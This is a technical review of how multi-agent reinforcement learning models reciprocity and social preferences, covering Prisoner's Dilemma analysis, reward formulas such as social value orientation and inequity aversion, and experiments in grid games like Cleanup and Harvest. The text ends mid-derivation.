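# Modelling reciprocity and changing social preferences in multi-agent cooperation

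## What a model of reciprocity has to do

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. An agent can therefore often gain at another's expense, but if every agent does so, the group can end up worse off than if none did. One remedy is reciprocity, in which an agent helps co-players (the other agents in the same game) that have helped it and withholds help from those that have not. A designer can write reciprocity in as a rule of play, or give the agent a social preference, which makes its utility depend on other agents' payoffs as well as its own. That preference can stay fixed or change with what a particular partner (a co-player the agent meets repeatedly) has done. Many of these ideas come from game theory and behavioural economics.

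### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game in which the problem appears. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation* (Damer and Gini, 2008), with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
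| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are material payoffs, which are what each player receives from the game before any concern for others is counted. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player gains by switching alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. A social dilemma is any game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

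Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because a player can now base its next move on the previous one. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. A partner playing grim trigger cooperates until someone defects on it, then defects for ever. Cooperating with it for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when γ is at least 1/2, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. At γ = 0.6, for example, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. A milder punisher such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, needs γ of at least 2/3 to make cooperation at least as good.

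So patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium practically any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both get more than 1. These pairs include 3 each, but also 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. Cooperation also requires memory. Garrido-Merchán notes that players who ignore the history of play can sustain only mutual defection, since they cannot punish past defections.

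### Why selfish learners usually end in defection

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. After each action the environment returns a reward, a number that in the plain version of a game is simply the material payoff. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the total future reward the agent expects from taking it, with later rewards discounted by γ. In Q-learning, a common method that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe, the agent keeps a table of Q-values, mostly picks the action with the highest one, and after each step nudges the entry it used towards what has just happened:

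Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how fast new experience overwrites old. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly to increase expected reward.

Suppose two such learners play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and, for now, that the partner cooperates with probability x regardless of what the agent did before. Cooperating earns the agent 3x on average, while defecting earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defecting therefore earns 1 + x more, and this advantage is largest against the most cooperative partner. A partner whose next move depends on the agent's present one could close the gap, but early in training, when both policies are close to random, there is little such dependence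 to detect. Each learner also treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. That is exactly right for a partner whose policy is frozen, as Garrido-Merchán points out, but wrong for one that is learning at the same time. Neither learner's update accounts for how its own defections teach the partner to defect.

Experiments mostly bear this out. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained two copies of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on a version of the dilemma where the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4. The pair finished with a joint payoff of 2 out of a possible 6, which is the result of mutual defection. Language models start out more cooperative, with something like human social habits. But when Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language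 Models*, trained several of them by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model maximising its own reward, every model family drifted to greedy play in all three games tested. In the repeated dilemma, agents trained without accounting for their partner's learning earned 1.0 per round. Adding a term that accounts for it raised this to 2.96.

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners, each with a strategy made of two numbers: p, the chance of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after it defected. Cooperating lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b. For each extra act of cooperation, a learner therefore loses c and gains b times the co-player's p − q, which is how much more likely the co-player is to cooperate after the learner cooperates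 than after it defects. Selfish learners therefore become more cooperative when the co-player's p − q exceeds c/b, and less cooperative otherwise.

With c/b at one half and a single learning rate, the population collapsed into unconditional defection. When learning rates varied widely around the same average, the slow learners still had a high p by the time the rest had stopped forgiving defections, and the population then reached a forgiving form of reciprocity with nearly the best possible payoffs. Zheng and colleagues report something similar for pairs of Q-learners, which cooperate when the learning rate α is low and the discount factor γ is high. Selfish learners can therefore learn to cooperate if there is already enough reciprocity to reward it, so a designer who wants cooperation reliably has to supply some reciprocity.

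### Coins and Cleanup

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses between a move labelled "cooperate" and one labelled "defect". A sequential social dilemma spreads the same conflict over many moves in space and time, so cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour rather than of any single move. Researchers even have to establish that the dilemma exists, typically by training different policies, playing them against each other and checking whether the resulting payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma.

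*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the rules of two games of this kind that come up repeatedly. In Coins, two players move around a five-by-five grid on which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking a coin of one's own colour therefore raises the joint total by 1, while taking the other player's lowers it by 1, so two players who ignore colour end up with a joint total of about zero on average. Two players who take only their own coins can collect roughly 50 over an episode of 500 steps.

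Cleanup is harder. Apples grow in one part of the map, and each gives a reward of 1 to whoever collects it. Waste builds up in a river elsewhere, slowing the apples' growth and eventually stopping it. Each episode starts with slightly more waste than it takes to stop growth, so someone has to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, while everyone else can stay among the apples and harvest those that grow as a result. Eccles and colleagues ran the game with five players, who could also fine one another.

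A reciprocating agent in Coins can count stolen coins, but it is not obvious what to count in Cleanup. An agent standing in the orchard might be free-riding, or it might be doing its half of a sensible division of labour. In a small two-player version, Morri and colleagues observed that the highest joint reward may require one agent to clean while the other picks apples, which leaves the cleaner with no reward from the environment. Unequal rewards are therefore poor evidence of defection.

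### Three ways to treat partners differently

Suppose an agent cooperates with a partner for six rounds, the partner defects in the seventh, and the agent defects in the eighth. Most people would call this reciprocity, but quite different mechanisms could have produced it.

An agent may reciprocate only to maximize its own material payoff over the whole relationship, punishing its partner because punishment keeps the partner cooperating. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls this instrumental reciprocity. The agent's strategy responds to the partner's moves, but its goal never changes.

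Or the agent may have fixed preferences about how others fare and have revised its beliefs about this partner. An inequity-averse agent, for example, loses utility from having less than others and also from having more. If it dislikes being ahead strongly enough, it will cooperate when it expects cooperation and defect when it expects defection. The partner's defection in round seven changed its expectations but not its preferences. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) models a related case, in which each player has a private, fixed degree of altruism and cooperation depends on what each believes about the other. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, the same game can have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, each self-fulfilling.

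Finally, the agent's attitude may have changed. An attitude is the weight an agent puts on a co-player's payoff: positive for goodwill, zero for indifference, negative for hostility. Sobel calls it intrinsic reciprocity when kindness raises this weight and unkindness lowers it, possibly to the point where the agent will give up some of its own payoff to harm the co-player. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, made the idea precise enough to test. They scored a co-player's kindness by the sacrifices it had accepted or refused in the past, and let the weight on its payoff rise with the score. They defined plain altruism as a weight that does not depend on the past.

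The difference shows when circumstances change. A selfish reciprocator has no reason to keep cooperating when the relationship is about to end. An agent whose attitude has soured may keep punishing when punishment no longer achieves anything. But it is often impossible to tell the two apart from a record of ordinary play. In Sobel's example, an executive named Paul loses his job and sabotages the company's files. He may want revenge, or a reputation as someone not to be pushed around, or he may have long disliked his boss and held back only because of the job. Sobel writes that it is easy to reject a model but nearly impossible to reject an approach.

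Experimenters can learn more by creating situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) had people play a repeated dilemma in which one player moved first. Every player made one choice for the case where the current round was the last and another for the case where it was not. Second movers could also make their choice depend on what the first mover did, so they didn't have to guess their partner's move. Someone who returns cooperation in earlier rounds but never in the last is cooperating for strategic reasons, and this was the most common motive. In the published version of their study, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) likewise found that behaviour was mostly selfish and forward-looking, and that past kindness had a subtler influence.

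The last-round test identifies only selfish strategists. A second mover who dislikes unequal outcomes and one who has grown to like the partner will both cooperate in the last round. Telling them apart would require another test, such as one in which the partner does harm without having had a choice. That harm should matter less to an agent that reciprocates kindness and unkindness than to one that looks only at outcomes. A designer who writes an agent's utility by hand knows which mechanism is at work, but the mechanism behind a trained policy is as hard to identify as the one behind a person's behaviour.

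### Requirements for an agent

We can ask what an agent should achieve without specifying how it works inside. Damer and Gini did this in a deliberately difficult setting, where two agents meet many times but never play the same game twice. Each game has new random payoffs and usually 16 moves for each agent. No move is labelled as cooperation or defection, so tit-for-tat has nothing to copy, and the agents must work out from the payoffs which moves are generous. Damer and Gini's own solution gives each agent an attitude and adds it to the payoffs. They also insisted, sensibly, that the test environment allow exploitation, because a method developed where nobody can cheat may have no defence against cheating.

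A model of reciprocity should meet three requirements. First, an agent should earn at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying only to minimise its payoff. Second, when its partner is willing to cooperate, the two should jointly do better than selfish play allows. Third, the agent should not keep cooperating with an opponent that has a history of not cooperating, although it can reasonably cooperate for a short time without return, for example in an opening move.

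In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. Unconditional defection therefore meets the requirements on safety but fails the one on joint gains. Unconditional cooperation does the reverse. When Morri and colleagues had a PPO learner play against an agent trained only to cooperate, the agent averaged 0.7, below the floor of 1, while the learner got 3.7.

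The requirements also conflict slightly. An agent that opens with cooperation against a constant defector scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which averages 0.9 over ten rounds and 0.99 over a hundred. This is strictly below the floor of 1, and any agent that is ever the first to cooperate runs the same risk. The floor is therefore more sensibly read as requiring that the total shortfall be small and stop growing.

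A larger gap is that the three requirements don't cover how the gains are divided. An agent can extort an adapting co-player by steering it into cooperating on terms that favour the agent. An agent that settles into taking 4.3 a round and leaving its partner 1.01 is above the floor, has raised both payoffs over mutual defection, and gives away nothing without return. Few people would call it a good partner, but it could meet all three requirements.

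With that addition, the requirements become questions one can put to any model of reciprocity:

- How far below its guaranteed floor does the agent fall against a hostile partner, and does the loss stop growing? In richer games the floor itself may be hard to define, and Piche and colleagues settled for testing their agents against greedy and learning opponents.
- With a willing partner, how close do the two come to the best joint payoff, and who gets the gain?
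- How much unreturned cooperation does the agent give before it stops, and does it withdraw from the offender alone or from everybody?
- When its treatment of a partner changes, has its strategy responded, has a belief been revised, or has its attitude moved?

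## Writing a fixed attitude to others into an agent's reward

The most direct way to make a learning agent care about its co-players is to change its reward. At each step, the designer's code combines the material payoffs by a formula and gives the agent the result as its reward, leaving the learning algorithm unchanged. Economists and psychologists devised most of these formulas to describe how people divide money and other goods, and from about 2017 reinforcement learning researchers adapted them for games such as Cleanup. The formulas' parameters stay fixed during play, so nothing a co-player does can change the preference itself.

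### The formulas

The linear attitude adds the co-player's payoff, multiplied by a weight a, to the agent's own:

U = own + a × other

Damer and Gini's attitudes give an agent the reward own + a × other, where a is the weight on the other agent's payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer wrote the same preference as (1 − α) × own + α × other in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), which makes a equal to α/(1 − α). They mostly kept α at or below one half, where an agent gives up payoff only if the total rises. At α = 0.75, a is 3, and the agent would give up 2 for its partner to gain 1, even though this lowers the total.

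Social Value Orientation (SVO) comes from psychology and expresses the attitude as an angle θ. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used the angle to set both weights, with "others" standing for the average payoff of everyone else:

U = own × cos θ + others × sin θ

The vector projection reward is cos θ times the agent's own payoff plus sin θ times the other agent's payoff. It gets its name because it measures how far the pair of payoffs extends in the direction θ. Dividing by cos θ gives the linear form, in which the other agent's payoff has weight a = tan θ, so an angle of 45° means a weight of 1. At 90° the reward depends only on the other agent's payoff, which no finite a can achieve.

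The projection replaced an older version that is a different preference, despite the shared name. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, first turned the payoffs into a reward angle and then fined the agent for missing its target:

reward angle = arctan(others / own)

U = own − w × |target angle − reward angle|

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation (3 each) and mutual defection (1 each) both give an angle of 45°, so an agent with a 45° target incurs no penalty in either case. It prefers mutual cooperation only because its own payoff is higher there. An agent with a 90° target still receives its own payoff in full, unlike an agent with the same target under projection.

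Inequity aversion depends on the gap between the payoffs. For two players, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wrote it as

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

α is the dislike of being behind, loosely envy, and β is the dislike of being ahead, loosely guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β at 1, it would throw the dollar away to shrink its lead, which they thought implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to cost the other player $1.25.

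The table applies each formula to the same two payoffs, first with the agent ahead and then with the agent behind.

| Preference | Settings | Agent gets 4, co-player 1 | Agent gets 1, co-player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attitude | a = 0.5 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| SVO, projection | θ = 45° | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| SVO, penalty | target 45°, w = 0.2, angles in radians | 3.89 | 0.89 |
| Inequity aversion | α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 3.25 | −0.50 |

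Rearranging the last row shows how it differs from the first two. While an inequity-averse agent is ahead, its utility equals (1 − β) × own + β × other, so it shows goodwill towards its co-player. When it falls behind, its utility becomes (1 + α) × own − α × other, so it is hostile. The weight on the co-player's payoff changes sign with the score, although the agent's preference stays fixed. The agent is therefore as hostile to a co-player that got ahead by luck as to one that got ahead by stealing.

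The formulas also differ in how much concern for others an agent needs before it cooperates. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that is certain to cooperate, defecting might pay 5 instead of 3 and leave the partner with 0. A linear agent then cooperates if a is at least 2/3, which corresponds to an SVO of about 34°. An inequity-averse agent needs β of at least 0.4, and the penalty version with a 45° target needs w of about 2.5. The formulas lead to quite different behaviour against a partner that defects, which the next section covers.

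### Early tests

Peysakhovich and Lerer started with the Stag Hunt, an easier game than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who hunt together get 2 each, a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone does badly. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, but the risk of hunting alone keeps selfish learners away from it. Making one of two learners care equally about both payoffs helped the pair reach the joint hunt almost as much as changing both. Both players prefer that equilibrium, so a learner that leans towards hunting leads the other to hunt too. This worked less well in larger groups. A single prosocial agent at the centre of a five-player star network could make a large difference, but even several sometimes had no effect when all the players were connected to each other.

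Fehr and Schmidt's formula needed more work, because it compares payoffs that arrive together. In a grid game one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and another at step 14, so somebody is always ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave each player a running score that fades over time,

score now = γλ × previous score + reward now,

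and applied envy and guilt to the differences in score. Here γ is the discount factor and λ a further decay setting. The agent pays the penalty at every step for as long as the gap lasts, so weights that look tiny can matter a great deal. Suppose the score fades by 5% a step and an agent level with the others eats one apple. Its lead is 1, then 0.95, and so on, adding up to about 20. If nobody else eats in the meantime, a β of 0.05 eventually costs it as much as the apple was worth. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β at 0.05 and α at 5.

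Groups of five agents were trained in Cleanup and in a second game, Harvest. Apples in Harvest grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and an area that loses its last apple stays bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone picks more slowly. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Learners without social preferences did badly in both games.

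When all five agents in Cleanup had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total reward rose well above the selfish level. Envy had no effect there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five could fine the over-pickers often enough to keep the orchard alive. Hughes and colleagues offer a persuasive explanation. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that cleaning is the quickest way to close the reward gap, because it grows apples for the others, while fining other agents does not remove any waste. In Harvest, agents only need to stop over-picking, and a well-timed fine can teach them to do so. When the researchers delayed the social part of the reward, the benefit disappeared. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from an early signal about consequences that would otherwise reach selfish learners only much later.

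Both remedies had drawbacks. Fines destroyed a large part of what the envious groups harvested. Guilt worked only if nearly all the agents had it, and Hughes and colleagues called their guilty agents "quite exploitable".

### One weight for everybody, or a mixture

Hughes and colleagues had found that the number of inequity-averse agents mattered, and McKee and colleagues studied the mix of attitudes in a population. They trained populations of 30 agents with the penalty version of SVO in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a form of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. They drew five agents for each episode. Twelve populations in each game were uniform, with all agents at the same angle of 0°, 45° or 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with average angles from 15° to 75° and a spread around each average. The table gives the mean total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents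 earn the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In the bottom row, where every agent is an altruist, some agents still had to eat the apples for there to be any reward. Most of the population worked for the others while a few specialised in collecting, so the total reward was high but very unequally divided. McKee and colleagues therefore preferred to compare median rewards, which were higher in the mixed populations, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

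They concluded that diversity helps, but the design supports this less firmly than the figures suggest. The best mixed groups had an average angle of 75°, and no uniform population was tested at that angle, so these groups differ from the uniform ones in their average as well as in their variety. An angle of 75° may simply be better than 90°, because it leaves each agent some reason to eat. Mixed and uniform populations share an average only at 45°, where mixing raised the total by about 15% in HarvestPatch, well within the variation between runs, and left the total in Cleanup close to zero. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread went with a somewhat higher median in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

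In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) asked whether agents with a mixture of social value orientations make good training partners. They used the projection formula to train agents at −15° (mildly competitive), 0°, 60° and 75° on two-player grid versions of the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where the worst outcome is for both players to defect. Players gather green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection, and when they meet, the mix each carries determines the payoffs. The four agents learned to carry clearly different mixes, while four selfish agents all carried much the same one.

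Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a selfish newcomer against them. In the Stag Hunt, the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected on everyone. Although the SVO agents varied in their attitudes, each had settled into cooperating or defecting whatever its partner did. None would reward the newcomer for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection was the best reply to all of them. With unfamiliar co-players, on a scale from 0 to 1, the newcomer scored 0.88 in the Stag Hunt and 0.74 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 0.86 and 0.78 for one trained with selfish partners.

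### Altruism and fairness in one formula

A linear agent is indifferent to how a total is divided as long as the weighted sum stays the same. An inequity-averse one may accept a small total if it is evenly divided. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which they wrote for a 2022 conference and posted in July 2026, combined the two motives using a function that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

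U = [s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The selfishness setting s divides the weight between the two players. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted average, and as ρ falls the smaller payoff counts for more. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these settings, payoffs of 4 for the agent and 1 for the co-player are worth 1.58, compared with 1.9 under the plain weighted average. An even split of the same total would be worth 2.5.

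These settings make the agent very generous. When payoffs are equal, it will give up more than 2 units of its own payoff for each unit its partner gains, well above the limit that Peysakhovich and Lerer recommended. Unlike a linear agent, it becomes less generous as it falls behind. When its payoff is a quarter of its partner's, it will give up only about 0.8 units for each unit its partner gains.

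Wei and colleagues applied the formula to returns, the discounted future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues had used past scores. They tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts fail. With the combined preference, both agents ended up cleaning in nine runs out of ten, compared with two out of ten for inequity-averse pairs and none for pairs trained on their average reward, where one agent always cleaned while the other ate. Total reward per step was 0.31 for the combined preference, 0.18 for the shared average and 0.14 for inequity aversion. The combined preference also came first in Harvest, at 0.72 against 0.58 for the next best, but on a single random seed.

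Varying one setting at a time showed what each motive contributed. More altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made both the work and the rewards unequal. More concern for fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly without increasing the amount of cleaning. Concern for fairness had less effect in Harvest, where Wei and colleagues varied it in groups of five. Performance hardly differed between ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. At ρ = −10 the groups did better, but their total reward still fell from its peak during training.

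### Putting payoffs on one scale

All these formulas assume that a payoff of 1 means the same to everybody. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give an example with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the record gets six years and the other gets one. An inequity-averse agent treats this five-year gap as unfair, although both cooperated. The prisoner with the record gets the longer sentence even after betraying a partner who cooperated, with five years to the partner's three.

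Their remedy is to place each agent's running score within its own range before comparing it with anyone else's:

adjusted score = (score − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

Mutual cooperation then gives both prisoners 0.67, and the false grievance disappears. The adjustment also fixes a fault in the penalty version of SVO. In Coins, a player who takes the other player's coin gains 1 while the other loses 2, which gives a reward angle of about −63°. A player who loses 1 to give the other 2 gets the same angle. When scores are between 0 and 1, the two actions have different angles.

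Demir and colleagues tested this in Harvest with ten agents, five of which received a reward of 1.5 per apple and five 0.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were penalised so heavily for receiving less than the others that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the apples. With the SVO penalty and a target of equality, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, which brought the rewards closer together because a beam in this version removes its target for 25 steps. Neither behaviour occurred with the adjusted methods. In Coins, a high-reward and a low-reward agent with adjusted inequity aversion learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster than with the original formula.

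The adjusted methods differed from the originals in three ways, so these comparisons don't show how much the common scale contributed. One of the other changes was a multiplier that strengthens the social part of the reward for agents whose actions affect others more. The designer has to set this multiplier by hand. The range is also questionable because it comes from what an agent has experienced so far. If an agent has had only bad outcomes, a slightly less bad one counts as close to its best.

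### Averages and pairs

In a group, the designer must also decide whether an agent compares itself with each co-player or with their average. Suppose an agent earns 2 while four others earn 8, 0, 0 and 0. The others average 2, so an SVO agent with a 45° target incurs no penalty. An inequity-averse agent compares itself with each co-player separately, so it is penalised both for earning less than one of them (envy) and for earning more than the other three (guilt). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, these penalties reduce its utility from 2 to about 0.9.

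Fehr and Schmidt divide the sum of these comparisons by the number of co-players, so that concern about inequality doesn't outweigh an agent's own payoff in a large group. But this also means each co-player matters less as the group grows. Peysakhovich and Lerer noted that an agent could add up the others' rewards instead of averaging them, which keeps each co-player's weight constant but lets their combined rewards outweigh the agent's own.

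Even the pairwise version of inequity aversion uses the same α and β for every co-player. The reward can respond to a particular co-player's score, but it treats co-players with the same score alike. The general form of Wei and colleagues' formula has a separate weight for each co-player. An agent whose regard for each co-player depends on how that co-player has behaved would need such weights and a rule for changing them.

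### Doing without others' rewards

Every agent described so far receives its co-players' rewards as numbers. This is easy in a simulation but much harder outside one, because a reward is internal to the agent that learns from it. Demir and colleagues relaxed this requirement a little by having each agent keep an estimate of how every co-player is doing. The agent updates the estimate when it can see that co-player, and otherwise uses the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. The estimates are therefore sometimes old and second-hand, but they are still based on rewards that agents report.

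*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes the need for co-players to report their rewards. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. The agent then feeds a co-player's observations and actions into the same model to estimate what it would have earned in the co-player's place. This estimate replaces the co-player's reward in the usual formulas. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can recognise that eating one is good for another agent.

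The agent can use the estimate in its learning in two ways. One method adds the social term to the reward. The other keeps the reward unchanged and adjusts the weight of each action in the policy update, so that an action gains credit when the others then do better than expected. Mohamed and colleagues also tried a look-ahead, in which the agent estimates the reward it could expect if it were in the co-player's position. This matters for cleaners, who seem to be doing badly just when apples are about to grow for them.

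The experiments covered three games, with eight fresh training runs for each chosen setting. In Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 by pulling a lever so that the other two can leave and collect 10 each, for a best possible total of 17. Selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned 0. The best agents using their own estimates of the rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

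In Cleanup, purely benevolent agents with access to true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 in total, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used their own reward estimates and the look-ahead collected about 12% fewer apples, but each took roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning. They also outperformed inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards. Those agents had no look-ahead and so wrongly judged cleaners to be worse off, which means the result doesn't show that estimated rewards are better than true ones. In Harvest, access to true rewards produced a larger total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

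When agents saw only a 15-by-15 window of the map, cooperation collapsed among inequity-averse agents that used the look-ahead, even though their reward estimates were as accurate as before. Benevolent agents that used the estimates in the policy update kept cooperating.

The method also needs more information than its name suggests, because during training every agent receives every other agent's observations and actions. Mohamed and colleagues point out that cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another, but such cars also have little reason to share their camera feeds. The estimate matches the co-player's true reward only if the same events reward everyone equally. To test unequal rewards, Mohamed and colleagues let two of the five agents in Cleanup value an apple at 2. The agents still cooperated, and the poorest agent still did better than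 under true rewards. But no method, with or without access to the true rewards, gave more or fewer apples to the agents that valued them twice as much.

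## How agents with fixed attitudes fare against defectors

A fixed attitude can make an agent cooperate, but the agent must also stop cooperating when its partner does not reciprocate. The simplest test of this is one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent knows its partner's move in advance. The agent should cooperate if its partner cooperates and defect if its partner defects, which is called conditional cooperation.

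### When a constant weight is enough

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. In the game used so far these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. For an agent with a linear attitude a and a partner that cooperates, cooperating is worth R + aR and defecting is worth T + aS, so the agent cooperates when

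a ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

If the partner defects, cooperating is worth S + aT and defecting is worth P + aP, so the agent defects when

a ≤ (P − S) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent cooperates with a cooperator only if a is at least 2/3, and defects against a defector only if a is at most 1/4. No constant weight meets both conditions, so none gives conditional cooperation in this game. An agent whose weight is between the two thresholds defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. At a = 0.5, for example, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 4.5, while cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 1.5.

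This happens because an agent sacrifices less to help a defector. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, compared with 2 and 3 when the partner cooperates.

An agent with an attitude above 2/3 cooperates with everybody. Against a constant defector it earns 0 a round, 1 less than it could guarantee itself by defecting, while the defector earns 5. More training won't fix this, because cooperating already gives the agent more of the reward it is trained on than defecting would. At a = 0.7, its reward against a defector is 3.5 if it cooperates and 1.7 if it defects. An agent that learns from the whole group's reward is open to similar exploitation in Cleanup, as a later section describes.

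Other payoffs are kinder to the linear attitude. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, derive equivalent thresholds for a utility of (1 − δ) × own + δ × other, where a equals δ/(1 − δ). They show that some weights give conditional cooperation only if R + P is greater than T + S. In other words, cooperating must cost less with a cooperator than with a defector. Raising both mutual payoffs by 1 is enough:

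| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two thresholds now trade places, and the same weights that produced perverse behaviour produce conditional cooperation.

| Weight a | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 5, 4, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defects on everyone | Defects on everyone |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Cooperates with defectors, defects on cooperators | Cooperates with cooperators, defects on defectors |
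| Above 2/3 | Cooperates with everyone | Cooperates with everyone |

Many games lie on the boundary. If cooperating always lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b, both thresholds equal c/b, and the agent helps either everybody or nobody. Coins works in much the same way. The victim of a theft loses twice what the thief gains, so an agent with a > 1/2 leaves the other player's coins alone even while that player steals from it.

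### Inequity aversion in the same game

With the original payoffs, an inequity-averse agent can be a conditional cooperator, which no linear agent can be. It still needs a guilt β of at least 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator. If its partner defects, it gets 1 from defecting and −5α from cooperating, where α is its envy, because cooperating leaves it 5 behind. It therefore defects even if α is zero. An agent with β = 0.5, for example, is a conditional cooperator whatever its envy.

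Other formulas also work, as long as the weight on the partner's payoff falls when the agent falls behind. For example, with the settings Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, their combined altruism and fairness formula makes mutual defection worth 1 and cooperating with a defector worth 0.84. Even that very generous agent therefore defects against a defector, though by a small margin.

Agents usually have to move without knowing what the partner will do. Suppose the agent expects cooperation with probability x. Comparing its expected utilities shows that it cooperates when

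x ≥ (1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1)

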